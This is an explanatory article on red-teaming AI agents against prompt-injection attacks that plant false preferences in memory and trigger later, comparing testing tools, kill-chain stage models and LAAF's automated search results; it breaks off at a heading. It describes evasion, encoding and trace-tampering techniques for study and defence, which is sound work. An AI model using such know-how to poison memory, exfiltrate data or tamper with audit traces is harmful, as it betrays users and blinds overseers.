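# Testing AI agents against attacks that unfold in stages

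## What does an agent store, and what do ordinary red-team tests check?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment system, and reading what those tools return. Much of what an agent reads, such as emails, web pages and shared documents, comes from strangers. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so a stranger can sometimes put an instruction in a document and get the agent to follow it. Developers and security researchers therefore attack agents themselves to find weak points before real attackers do, and they have built tools that automate much of the work.

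Most red-team tests of agents look for attacks that work immediately. But many agents now store information between tasks, such as past conversations, facts about the user, indexed files and saved procedures. Hostile text can sit in that store while the agent works normally, then cause harm days later when the user makes an ordinary request. If the text arrived in an email, that email may be gone by then, and a tester who stopped after the agent's first reply would have recorded a pass. To catch such an attack, a tester has to follow the text from its arrival, through storage, to the request that triggers it.

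### The cycle of reading, acting and storing

A language model does not by itself remember earlier work. Any earlier work it takes into account must be in its context window, the limited stretch of text it processes at one time. A session is one run of an agent with its own working context, which the system discards at the end. Anything the agent needs after the session must therefore be stored outside that context. What an agent keeps for later requests is called persistent state.

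*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that pass through agent memory, describes the memory cycle. At the start of a session, the memory system searches its store for entries relevant to the user's request and places them before the request in a fresh context window. The agent then calls a tool, reads the result, perhaps calls another, and replies. Afterwards, the memory system receives a record of the session (the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results and the final reply) and writes some version of it to the store.

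The same cycle fits in two lines of notation. Let *M*(*t*) be the contents of the store after session *t*, *x*(*t*) the user's request in that session, and *τ*(*t*) everything that happened in it. Then

- the text that the agent gets back at the start is *c*(*t*) = *ρ*(*M*(*t*−1), *x*(*t*));
- the store after the session is *M*(*t*) = *U*(*M*(*t*−1), *τ*(*t*)).

Here *ρ* stands for whatever search a product runs, and *U* for whatever it does when it writes to memory. The record *τ*(*t*) includes tool results, so a sentence from a stranger's email can be stored just as the user's own words can. *U* often does more than copy. Memory systems extract facts, merge entries, rewrite them and link them to one another. Yang and colleagues point out that this process can turn an untrusted observation into a stored preference, summary or procedure.

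Persistent state comes in four kinds, which differ in who can write to them.

Carried-over history is the transcript of an earlier conversation, which the agent gets back when the conversation resumes. In an example from *Multi-turn conversation*, part of Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation, a developer restores a saved session and continues it. Depending on the underlying service, either the model provider or the application stores the history. It contains everything that passed through the conversation, including any hostile text.

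Memory, in the narrower sense, consists of entries about the user and the work that the agent or its memory system selects and saves. Some products store a list of extracted facts, while others use linked notes, a graph of people and things, or a hierarchy that keeps some material more readily available than the rest. An attacker normally has no direct access to this store and has to get the agent to write the entries.

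A document index is a searchable collection of files. The agent retrieves passages from it that resemble the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a file can add text that the agent may read, and in many organisations a large number of people can do this.

Skills are reusable procedures, made up of written instructions and sometimes code, that the agent loads when a task seems to call for them. Not every product has them. PraisonAI's *Store Types*, the documentation of one agent framework, divides storage into conversation history, documents, and learned facts. Unlike other stored content, a skill is something the agent is supposed to follow, so an attacker who plants a hostile sentence in one doesn't have to disguise it as an instruction, as they would in a document.

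### One email, many invoices

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker controls the user's input, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker embeds the instructions in content that reaches the model by another route. Microsoft's engineers call the indirect kind cross-domain or cross-prompt injection, abbreviated to XPIA throughout their tools. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* gives the simplest case, in which an attacker emails someone knowing that a language model will summarise the message.

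Yang and colleagues build on that case with an example in which an attacker sends an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory that acts on the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the statement as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

For example, on Monday the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The agent reads the hostile email among thirty others and writes a good summary, and the memory system stores a new preference about invoices. Storing hostile content in persistent state like this is called planting. On Thursday the user asks the agent to send an invoice to a customer. The memory system retrieves the preference because it is relevant, and the agent also sends a copy to an outside recipient, although no one attacked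 the agent that day.

Dormant, triggered and persistent describe different properties of such an attack, though people often confuse them. The attack is dormant from Monday to Thursday because the content is in the store but has not yet caused harm. Thursday's request is the trigger. If the user had asked for help with a flight on Wednesday, the entry would have had no effect. The entry is persistent if it survives after Monday's request, whether or not it causes harm. If it remains after Thursday, it will also affect how the agent handles the next invoice, though the attack is no longer dormant by then. If the memory system overwrites the entry on Tuesday, say because the user states a real preference about invoices, the attack was dormant for a day and never caused harm.

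An attack can also persist without ever being dormant. Suppose Monday's task had been to read the inbox and send an invoice. The agent immediately leaks the invoice and also stores the preference. A tester would catch the leak but could easily think the matter closed, even though the preference is still in the store.

### What a success rate counts

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, as a real adversary would. Its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and the OWASP AI Exchange, uses a simple version. The tester sends *N* prompts, counts the *C* replies in which the model complied or did not refuse, and reports *C*/*N* as a percentage. The tester also reports separate rates for clear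 refusals and for ambiguous replies.

The test result depends on what counts as a run and where the run ends. According to Yang and colleagues, the standard rate measures success in the session where the attacker's text comes in. By that measure the Monday session is a clean run, even though it left a harmful line in a database. Counting refusals would also miss this failure, because the user asked for a summary of the inbox and the agent had no reason to refuse.

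Existing tests differ in how much of this they could detect, depending on what the tester sends, how long the exchange lasts, and what the scorer can see.

### Single-turn scans

A single-turn scan sends separate prompts and scores each reply. garak, a scanner for language models, works mainly this way. Its many probes simulate attacks on the model, and its detectors check the model's outputs for signs that an attack worked. On its package page, garak's developers describe the target as a language model or dialog system and compare the tool to the scanners that network engineers use. Prompt injection is one of many weaknesses it tests for, along with data leakage, toxicity and misinformation.

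The basic test here is "single-turn" in that the scanner sends a prompt and judges the output. Some probes may go beyond a single turn, since the developers also mention dynamic and adaptive ones. For stored attacks, the length of the exchange matters less than the fact that the scanner judges the output. If a tester ran such a scanner on a chat product with memory switched on, some of the prompts might well be saved to memory, and a detector that reads replies could not find them there.

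Atta, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *LAAF*, writing that garak lacks memory persistence and cross-session triggering. They are presenting a competing tool, so they have an interest in reporting such gaps. Garak's scheme of probes and detectors is consistent with their claim but does not prove it by itself.

### Multi-turn tests, and a disputed claim about PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is Microsoft's open-source framework for automated red-teaming. It can run attacks over several turns as well as send separate prompts. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes the usual setup, in which a second language model acts as the attacker. The attacking model writes a prompt, the system under test replies, and a scorer judges whether the objective has been met. If not, the attacking model uses the reply to write its next prompt, and the loop continues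 until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

One multi-turn attack, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and escalates a little at each turn. If the target refuses, it steps back and tries a different angle. Another attack searches a tree of possible prompts and drops the weak branches. Simpler attacks work without an attacking model. They send a fixed series of prompts, or spread a request over several turns so that no single message looks unsafe. According to Microsoft, such attacks tend to draw out harmful replies more reliably than single prompts because they exploit the conversation history. They also require more requests.

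This is hard to reconcile with the LAAF paper, in which Atta and colleagues write that PyRIT supports multi-turn testing but treats the turns as independent. Read literally, that is wrong. In an adaptive attack, each prompt depends on the last reply. Even a fixed series of prompts goes into one conversation, so the target has the first three prompts in its context when it answers the fourth. A tester can also load an earlier conversation into a new attack, and Microsoft's *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)* gives sample code for resending the history and continuing the conversation.

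The LAAF paper then makes a narrower criticism, which holds up better. It says PyRIT does not divide an attack into stages and use the text that succeeded at one stage as the starting point for the next. Microsoft's description of PyRIT's multi-turn attacks includes nothing equivalent. PyRIT's attacking model builds on a conversation that has one objective and one end. The option to load earlier history is a partial exception, since carried-over history is one of the four kinds of persistent state, but the tester gives that history to the model directly, without using the agent's own storage and retrieval.

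The Cloud Security Alliance, which has no rival product to promote, reached a similar conclusion. It found that PyRIT fully supports multi-turn adversarial conversations and that this part is ready for production. It found no support for tracking an agent's state, because PyRIT examines a model's replies and cannot see what the agent holds internally. Support for testing tool use is partial, because a tester can score what the model writes about using a tool but cannot observe the actual call. The Alliance put PyRIT's support at 80% for testing agents at the prompt level and 40% for validating the behaviour of a whole agent system. These figures look more like rough ratings than counts, but they indicate fairly clearly that PyRIT is better suited to testing prompts than whole systems.

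In the invoice case, failing to check tool calls may matter as much as failing to check memory. Suppose the agent sends the customer's invoice, copies it to the outside address, and replies that the invoice has gone out. A scorer that reads only the reply would pass the run, because the reply is true.

Two things in the evaluation could mislead a reader in a hurry. It rates "memory poisoning detection" as supported, and its test plan for this consists of twenty prompts. Many of them falsely claim that the model earlier received some permission or instruction, and others simply announce a new rule or give an order. The tester sends each prompt once, and a classifier checks whether the model refused. This is a fair test of whether a model gives way to false claims about its past or its rules, but nothing enters a store and nothing comes back out of one. In terms of the example, the tester has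 told the agent to its face that the user likes invoices forwarded. (The plan also prints results, including an exploit success rate of 5% for memory poisoning. They appear under "expected output format" and are best read as a specimen.)

The word "memory" can also mislead. PyRIT has a component of that name, and the evaluation gives it full marks for persistent logging. But Microsoft's *Memory Data Types* shows that this component is PyRIT's own database, where it keeps test prompts and the scores that the replies received. It has no connection with anything the agent stores.

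Some of the evaluation may also describe an older release. It speaks throughout of "orchestrators", where Microsoft's present documentation has attacks and executors.

### Tests that place content and wait

PyRIT also has a workflow for indirect prompt injection, which comes much closer to the invoice email. Microsoft's reference page, *pyrit executor workflow*, describes three steps. PyRIT first places the hostile content where the target will find it, such as in a file store. It then runs a callback, a function supplied by the tester that makes the target process the content and returns the response. Finally, a scorer may judge that response. If the tester cannot automate the second step, a manual version pauses until someone triggers the system by hand and pastes in its output.

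Kutal (2025) used this workflow against a document index. His AI Recruiter uses GPT-4o to match résumés to job descriptions, and finds candidates by searching a database of résumés by meaning. The attack is a doctored résumé that pushes the selection towards one candidate. The applicant who submits it never talks to the model. The text stays in the index until the system searches for someone to fill a job. PyRIT can therefore already test at least one kind of persistent state as well as conversations.

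A tester could probably use the same workflow for the Monday and Thursday sessions, with some effort. Microsoft deliberately keeps the callback generic, so a tester could write one that has the agent read the inbox, closes the session, opens a new one and asks for an invoice. But the result would contain only the response from the processing step, the response from the setup step and a score if there is one. If the invoice did not leak, the tester would not know whether the memory system never stored the preference, stored it but failed to find it, or found it and the agent ignored it. Those are three different defences, and only some of them are likely to work next time.

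In 2026 Microsoft released a second framework, RAMPART, built on PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes PyRIT as suited to security researchers who probe a finished system from outside, and RAMPART as a tool for engineers who are still building one and want safety tests alongside their ordinary software tests. Microsoft's *XPIA*, the RAMPART documentation page on indirect injection, lists the phases of a test. The tester's code puts the injected content into a data source, waits for indexing to finish, and sends the agent a harmless request that leads it to retrieve the content. An evaluator then checks whether the attacker's objective was met, and the framework removes the content.

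The request is never adversarial, which matches the situation on Thursday. The evaluator can check the agent's tool calls and their arguments, so a test can check whether the agent sent an email to an outside address, regardless of what it told the user. If a test comes out safe, but the connection to the agent exposes only replies and no tool calls have been observed, RAMPART changes the verdict to undetermined. By that rule, many safe results from reply-only tests of agents would count as undetermined.

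The documented phases don't include inspecting the agent's memory or running a second session after the first has ended. The clean-up removes the file or email that the tester placed. If the agent has saved a preference based on that email, the preference is stored separately, and a tester would presumably have to find and delete it by hand. If it stays there, it could spoil the next test.

### Agent environments that score one task at a time

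AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, also supplies the agent's environment. Yang and colleagues, who took their task templates from it, describe four domains: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each has tools and a state that changes as the agent uses them, so a payment made in the banking domain alters the account. Every task has an objective and an automatic check of whether the agent achieved it. The score depends on what happened in the environment, which answers the complaint about scoring only the agent's reply.

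AgentDojo, however, tests each task separately. To study memory, Yang and colleagues had to link its tasks into longer sequences, run each task as its own session, carry the state of the environment from one session to the next, and add a memory system. They also had to check that no task would make a later one impossible. In the original benchmark, an agent fails if it reads the invoice email and leaks an invoice within the same task, but a leak that would happen two tasks later goes undetected because the test ends after the first task.

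### The invoice email under each kind of test

Testers could apply each method in its standard form, without extra scripting, to the same email and the same agent with memory.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What can show up | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn scan | Sends the false preference as a prompt and scores the reply | Whether the model agrees to forward invoices when a prompt tells it to | The email as a route in, the stored entry, any later invoice |
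| Multi-turn test | Works towards the same goal over several turns of one conversation | Whether the model gives way to gradual pressure | The same, and any tool call that the reply does not mention |
| Placed-content test | Puts the email in the inbox and has the agent process it | A leak in that conversation; in RAMPART, the forwarding call itself | Whether a preference went into memory, and what it does in a new session |
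| One-task agent environment | Gives the agent a task during which it reads the email | A leak that happens before the task ends | Everything after the task |

The results depend heavily on the task the tester chooses. If the tester asks for a summary of the inbox, as the user did on Monday, all four methods can report a pass even though the false preference is already in the store. If the tester has the agent read the email and send an invoice in one run, the last two may well catch a leak. The developer will then learn that the agent trusts its email too much, but not whether deleting the email is enough to end the problem. To find that out, the tester has to let the agent read the email, close the session, check the store, and then ask the agent to send an invoice in a new session.

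## How can one attack be divided into stages?

A tester following the invoice email from Monday to Thursday needs to know which points to check. Several groups of researchers have listed stages for this purpose, but they disagree about what the stages are and what order they come in.

The idea of dividing an attack into stages comes from network security. In 2011, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin described an intrusion into a computer network as a "kill chain", a series of steps that runs from studying the target to doing the damage. They argued that breaking any one step stops the intrusion. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, groups them by purpose, such as keeping a foothold or getting data out. Researchers working on AI agents borrow from this work. For example, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides offensive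 security work into stages, and its persistence and exfiltration stages match ATT&CK categories.

### Four lists of stages

Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI) attacks hide an instruction in an agent's memory, document index or tool outputs, where it waits for some condition. Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, divide such an attack into six stages. The attacker studies how the system frames its instructions, then submits the hostile content. The content takes effect, and the resulting behaviour persists across prompts or sessions. The last two stages are evasion (disguising the content from filters) and trace tampering (interfering with the audit record).

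*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way to deliver malware, which it calls promptware, and divides an attack into seven stages. The first is initial access, when hostile text enters the model's context. The second is privilege escalation, which here means jailbreaking, or getting the model to do what its training or its developer's instructions tell it to refuse. The third is reconnaissance, or finding out which files, tools and storage the agent can reach. The fourth is persistence, and the fifth is command and control, a channel through which the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised agent. The sixth is lateral movement, the spread to other agents, users or applications, and the seventh is "actions on objective", the theft or damage itself.

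*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, gives a third list of stages, organized by what happens to the hostile content. An attacker inserts the content, and the agent encounters it, treats it as an instruction or as evidence, and acts on it. The content may then persist or spread. In the final stage, the defender detects the attack, contains it and recovers.

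Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies a system that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. Errico divides an attack into only four stages: injection, hijacking (the agent mistakes hostile content for a legitimate instruction), execution (the agent calls a tool with parameters that the attacker controls) and impact.

| Position | LPCI | Promptware | Agents of Chaos | AARM |
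|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Initial access | Insertion | Injection |
| 2 | Logic-layer injection | Privilege escalation | Exposure and selection | Hijacking |
| 3 | Trigger execution | Reconnaissance | Interpretation and planning | Execution |
| 4 | Persistence or reuse | Persistence | Activation and action | Impact |
| 5 | Evasion and obfuscation | Command and control | Persistence and propagation | – |
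| 6 | Trace tampering | Lateral movement | Detection, containment and recovery | – |
| 7 | – | Actions on objective | – | – |

AARM's list is short because Errico built it around one checkpoint, between hijacking and execution. According to Errico, the hijacking happens inside the model, where nobody can observe it, and the impact happens in outside systems that AARM does not control. The list has no stage for storage, and persistent memory appears only as one of the places where an attacker can embed content.

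That suits Thursday better than Monday. Errico gives an example of memory poisoning that closely resembles the invoice case: an agent's memory holds a false preference for copying emails that contain financial data to an outside address. On Thursday the agent retrieves such a preference, treats it as genuine and tries to send the copy. A check on outgoing email could stop it, since the user named only the customer as recipient, but on Monday there is no suspicious email to stop. Errico accepts that AARM does not fully prevent memory poisoning, because it works at the level of the session rather than the memory store.

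Even if the check stops Thursday's copy, the false preference is still in the store and will come back with the next invoice, so the recovery stage in *Agents of Chaos* is worth having. Researchers have given recovery little attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues counted, 247 aim at prevention. Only 14 repair damaged state, for example by cleaning up memory, and two support recovery after an incident.

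### Where the lists disagree

In LPCI, reconnaissance comes before entry, when the attacker probes the system from outside to learn how it marks off instructions and which roles it recognises. In the promptware model, reconnaissance comes after entry. The injected text gets the language model to reveal what the agent can reach, and the attack's next step depends on that information.

One attack could include both outside probing and an injected search for tools and files, but the two leave evidence in different places. Outside probing would appear, if at all, as odd requests in earlier sessions. The injected search would appear in the trace (the record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, memory operations and outputs) of the session that the attacker has already entered. Some attacks need neither. Brodt and colleagues note that many attackers work out all their steps in advance for a particular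 product. Whoever sent the invoice email, for example, only had to guess that the user's agent sends invoices.

Evasion is the fifth stage in LPCI, although an attacker normally has to disguise content before submitting it. Brodt and colleagues do not make evasion a separate stage, because it can occur at any stage. At initial access, it includes hiding text from human readers and getting past input filters. Evasion can also include giving an instruction that takes effect only at a later turn. This may get around a defence in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted content, so that the content cannot add steps.

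The promptware approach is more useful to a tester here because an input filter, a scan of the memory store and a monitor on outgoing email are separate defences, and a single score for evasion would not show the developer which of them had failed. Trace tampering is a better candidate for a separate stage than evasion because it is a distinct act with its own target, and a tester can check for it directly.

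For stored attacks, the most important disagreement is over whether persistence comes before or after the trigger, and the LPCI paper itself gives both orders. Its six-stage list puts trigger execution third and persistence fourth, but its four-phase "operational flow" (injection, storage, trigger and execution) puts storage before the trigger. Atta and colleagues pair storage with persistence in a table comparing the two accounts, but do not explain why the order changes.

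Their definitions may partly explain this. They allow the trigger to be immediate, and they define persistence as successfully injected behaviour continuing across later prompts or sessions. The list therefore fits an agent that leaks an invoice on Monday and also saves the false preference. The operational flow fits an agent that only saves the preference on Monday, then leaks the invoice on Thursday.

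*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by three of the LPCI authors, puts storage before execution. It models the attack as a machine that moves through six states: reconnaissance, injection, storage and persistence, dormancy, activation and execution, and finally evasion and tampering. None of the four lists in the table treats dormancy as a separate stage.

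*Agents of Chaos* places persistence after activation, even though many attacks in the review cannot happen in that order. Of its 34 attacks on memory or document retrieval, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted content, which must therefore already be in storage. Truong-Le and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the review, stressing that insertion and activation may be far apart in time.

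### Planting and trigger in symbols

A much simpler model has only two stages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, use the term Sleeper Attack for any attack that an adversary plants in one interaction and that takes effect in another. An interaction is everything the agent does in response to one user request. For interaction number *t*,

- *x*(*t*) is the user's request;
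- *s*(*t*) is the persistent state when the interaction starts;
- *g*(*t*) is the sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one;
- *h*(*t*) = (*x*(*t*), *s*(*t*), *g*(*t*)) is the full history of the interaction.

The system updates its state after each interaction, as in the memory cycle, but this update is now written as *s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *h*(*t*)). *U*, which stood for the update in that cycle, is now 1 if the attacker achieves a stated objective during the interaction and 0 if not.

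Let "adv" mark a history or a state that contains hostile content. The attack then has to meet these conditions:

- planting: *s*adv(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *h*adv(*t*)), with *U*(*h*adv(*t*)) = 0;
- trigger: *U*(*h*adv(*t*+*k*)) = 1, for some later interaction *t*+*k*.

The agent reads hostile content and the system stores it, but the attacker doesn't achieve the objective until *k* interactions later. In that later interaction, the agent chooses its actions based on the new request, its earlier history, the contaminated state and what it has done so far. The stored content can therefore influence the agent even if everything new it reads in that interaction is harmless.

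In the invoice case, Monday's request for an inbox summary is interaction *t*. The agent reads the hostile email but sends no invoice, so *U* = 0. The memory system saves the false preference, which is now part of *s*adv(*t*+1). Wednesday's request for help with a flight is interaction *t*+1. The system then updates its state again, and the preference has to survive that update too. Thursday's invoice is interaction *t*+2. The agent sends the copy to the outside address, so *U* = 1 and *k* = 2.

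The result depends on how the tester states the objective. Monday scores 0 when the objective is to steal an invoice. If the objective were to plant a false preference, Monday would score 1 and the attack would already have succeeded. Both are reasonable to test, but readers cannot tell which one an attack success rate measures unless the report states the objective.

The definition also excludes an attack that persists but is never dormant. For example, if the agent already leaks an invoice on Monday, *U* is 1 at planting.

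Li and colleagues' definition of persistent state includes carried-over conversation history, along with memory and skills, so the planting and the trigger can be two requests in the same conversation. To test whether an attack survives the end of a session, a tester has to close the session between the two requests, which the definition does not require.

### Do attacks keep to the order?

Brodt and colleagues offer the kill chain as an aid to structured thinking, but acknowledge that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once. None of the 36 incidents and studies they surveyed covers all seven stages.

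The way agents work also makes it unlikely that the stages of an attack follow a fixed order. Shahriar and colleagues describe an agent's run as a loop of eight steps. The agent takes in the request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and reviews its own work. Simple agents omit some of these steps, and an agent may choose, act and observe many times within one plan. Hostile content can enter whenever the agent retrieves or observes something. The agent could act on that content at once and store it afterwards, or store it first and act on it weeks later.

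Two papers from 2026 classify attacks without using time. In one of them, *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, which classifies attacks by how the attacker constructs the injected text, for instance by making it look as if it came from a more authoritative source. They list kill-chain stages among the incompatible ways earlier researchers organised the field. They regard memory poisoning across sessions as a new channel for delivering text constructed in familiar ways.

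By that standard, the invoice email is the same attack whether the agent leaks an invoice on Monday or saves a preference and leaks one on Thursday. The text is the same in both cases, so a tester can keep the wording fixed and change only the timing. Any difference in the results then comes from the delay and from what the system does in between. But the developer may have to fix different parts of the system in the two cases, and classifying the text doesn't show which parts.

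McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, divides an attack into seven parts. Five of them make up the hostile text:

- the carrier, which is the harmless-looking content around the instruction;
- any concealment;
- the wording that breaks off the trusted context;
- any wording that changes what the agent is willing or able to do;
- the payload, which is the instruction itself.

The remaining parts are the routes by which the text enters and the results return to the attacker. Several of the seven are optional. In the invoice case, the carrier is an ordinary email, the payload is the false preference, and the invoices reach the attacker by email. McHugh records persistence in a separate field, which here would contain "memory".

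McHugh also matches these parts to the promptware stages, and notes that the stages are optional and don't have to run in order. The list of parts describes well what the attacker sent but gives less information about what happened next. For example, the entry for the invoice email would probably be the same whether the preference lasted until Thursday or the memory system overwrote it on Tuesday.

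Truong-Le and colleagues combine the two approaches. They sort each attack into one of eight classes by mechanism, and separately record where the content enters and what activates it. In 28 of the attacks, outside content takes effect as soon as the agent processes it. In ten, the content enters through a write to memory and takes effect when the agent recalls it. These figures describe published research, not how often attackers use each method.

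Even deciding what counts as one attack took considerable judgement. Two coders reading the same sources listed 367 different attacks between them before they reconciled their work, and only 164 appeared on both lists.

### Stages as conditions

The objection rules out a fixed timetable, but one stage can still depend on another having happened first. Brodt and colleagues identify some of these dependencies. Command and control requires persistence and an agent that fetches untrusted content from the internet. Persistence is optional for the other promptware stages. An attacker can also skip jailbreaking if the request is for something the agent would do anyway, such as an office agent sending a copy of an invoice.

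For the invoice to leak through memory on Thursday, five things have to happen:

1. The agent reads the email.
2. The memory system writes the false preference to the store.
3. The preference survives until the user asks for an invoice.
4. The memory system retrieves it for that request.
5. The agent acts on it and sends the copy.

Each depends on the one before. Reconnaissance, disguise and trace tampering may help the attacker, but the leak can happen without them. The probability of a leak by this route is therefore

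*P*(leak) = *P*(read) × *P*(written | read) × *P*(survives | written) × *P*(retrieved | survives) × *P*(sent | retrieved),

where the vertical bar means "given that" and each condition includes all the earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues similarly multiply the probabilities of injection, persistence, trigger, execution and evasion. Their model is theoretical rather than measured, and two of its terms need care.

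Their trigger term is the probability that the right condition occurs within a reasonable time, so it depends on how long the tester waits. If each later request has a 10% chance of setting off the attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten requests does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Testing the same agent with only one later request would give 10%.

Their evasion term has a different problem. If the probability of success includes the probability of escaping detection, an attack that someone notices counts as a failure. But if the attacker gets the invoice on Thursday and someone notices the leak on Friday, the attack has already succeeded by Li and colleagues' definition. It seems better to report detection separately.

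An example with invented numbers shows why the separate conditions are worth measuring. Suppose a tester runs the invoice test 100 times and the agent reads the email every time. The memory system writes the preference in 40 runs. The preference survives in 30 of those, and the memory system retrieves it in 15. The agent sends the copy in 12. The overall attack success rate is 12%, but the agent sends the copy in 80% of the runs in which it receives the preference (12 of 15). The overall rate is low mainly because the memory system often fails to save the preference or find it again, rather than because the agent resists. If the developer later improves the search so that it finds every surviving preference, and the agent behaves as before, the success rate will double to 24%.

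The retrieval condition also differs between products. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between planted content that is retrieved only when it is relevant to a request, such as a passage in a document index, and memory entries that the product adds to every conversation. An always-loaded entry is certain to reach the model's context, which they describe as guaranteed reactivation, but the agent may still ignore it or have no occasion to use it. If the user's agent loads every saved preference each time, the false one is also present on Wednesday, when the agent is looking for a flight and has no invoice to send.

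A tester who treats stages as conditions can also start in the middle of the attack. If the memory system never writes the preference, the tester can add it to the store by hand and then test retrieval and action. This shows the developer what would happen if a better-worded email got the preference stored, though it does not show that an attacker could get that far.

The same harm can have other causes. If the hostile email is still in the inbox on Thursday, the agent might open it while looking up the customer's address and follow it directly, even with nothing stored in memory. Errico also describes intent drift, in which an agent's own reasoning gradually leads it away from the user's request without any attacker. So when an invoice goes to the wrong address, the tester still has to find out whether the stored preference was responsible. One way is to repeat Thursday's request with only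 the preference removed. If the copy still goes out, cleaning the memory will not be enough.

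## How does an automated tool attack one stage after another?

Whoever wrote the invoice email had to guess at wording that would get past every obstacle between the inbox and the outgoing invoice. A tester has to do the same and may need many attempts. LAAF, the Logic-layer Automated Attack Framework, automates this search one stage at a time. Atta and colleagues built it around the six LPCI stages, from reconnaissance to trace tampering. It is a useful example because they published how many attempts each stage took.

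### The search loop

At each stage, LAAF repeats the following steps:

1. It generates a candidate, a piece of hostile text built from one or more techniques.
2. It sends the candidate to the model together with a system prompt that represents the current stage. A system prompt is the text in which a developer tells a model what its job is and which rules apply.
3. It classifies the reply as executed, blocked, warning or unknown. (The formal definition has only the first three.)
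4. If the reply counts as executed, LAAF stops working on that stage and uses variations of the winning text as candidates for the next one.
5. Otherwise it changes the candidate and tries again, until it reaches the limit on attempts.

The kind of change depends on how many attempts have failed since the last success. For the first ten attempts, LAAF varies the text that worked at the previous stage, using only techniques from the same category. After ten failures it disguises the text with a different encoding, and after twenty it adds a technique from another category. Throughout the search, 30% of the candidates are new random texts. Without them, the tool could use all its attempts on variations of a text that worked at the previous stage but cannot work at this one. Atta and colleagues describe the 30% share as a rule of thumb and have not yet systematically tested other values.

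Let *π*(*i*) be the order in which LAAF tries candidates at stage *i*, and let *f* be the classification of the reply. The winner *p**(*i*) is the first candidate in *π*(*i*) for which *f* = executed. The next stage starts with the batch *B*(*i*+1) = *μ*(*p**(*i*)), where *μ* produces variations of its input.

The tool therefore looks for one text that works once. That might be enough for an attacker, but a developer learns little from it about how reliable the attack is, because language models can answer the same text differently each time. A text that works nine times in ten and one that works once in fifty both count as a breakthrough. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times against the target, without any chat history, and reporting the share of successes. Atta and colleagues report when each stage first broke,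 but not how often the successful text works.

The 49 techniques fall into six categories:

- encoding, which changes how the text is written so that a filter may not recognise it (11 techniques);
- structural, which places the instruction in a document's formatting or metadata (8);
- semantic, which recasts the request so that it seems legitimate (8);
- layered, which combines several disguises (5);
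- trigger, which ties the instruction to a later event or condition (12);
- exfiltration, which gets the model to put data where the attacker can collect it (5).

These could yield 2.8 million different candidates, by Atta and colleagues' count. A scan uses at most 600 of them on each model, so the search order matters a good deal.

### The runs of 9 March 2026

Atta and colleagues ran LAAF three times in one day against five models, with up to 100 attempts per stage. Their breakthrough rate is the share of the six stages in which at least one attempt succeeded. It averaged 84% over all models and runs, ranging from 83% to 86% across the three runs.

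For the second run they also give the number of attempts before each stage broke. A dash means that 100 attempts failed.

| Model | Reconnaissance | Injection | Trigger | Persistence | Evasion | Trace tampering | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 39 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59 | 18 | 4 | 3 | – | 26 | 210 |
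| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 1 | 7 | 5 | – | 19 | 232 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | – | 97 | 15 | – | 28 | 373 |

The whole run took 65 minutes. Atta and colleagues put the cost of scanning all five models at less than a dollar. They chose the limit of 100 attempts to keep a scan quick and cheap enough for a developer to run before each release.

The overall rate looks very stable, but the rates for individual models varied more. LAAF broke five of GPT-4o mini's six stages in the first run, four in the second and three in the third, so the model's rate fell from 83% to 50%. The abstract describes each model's rate as stable within 17 percentage points, or one stage, but GPT-4o mini's fell by about 33 points, or two stages.

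The abstract also names layered and semantic techniques as the most effective. But of the 25 stages broken in the second run, encoding techniques broke 13, exfiltration six, and semantic and trigger techniques three each. Layered techniques broke none. Atta and colleagues expected layering to do well because they assume that each extra disguise lowers the chance of detection. The chart that puts layered techniques ahead shows estimates, as they acknowledge, not results from separate trials of each category. The counts from the second run aren't a fair ranking either, because LAAF switches to encoding after ten failures, which gives that category extra chances.

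### What a broken stage means

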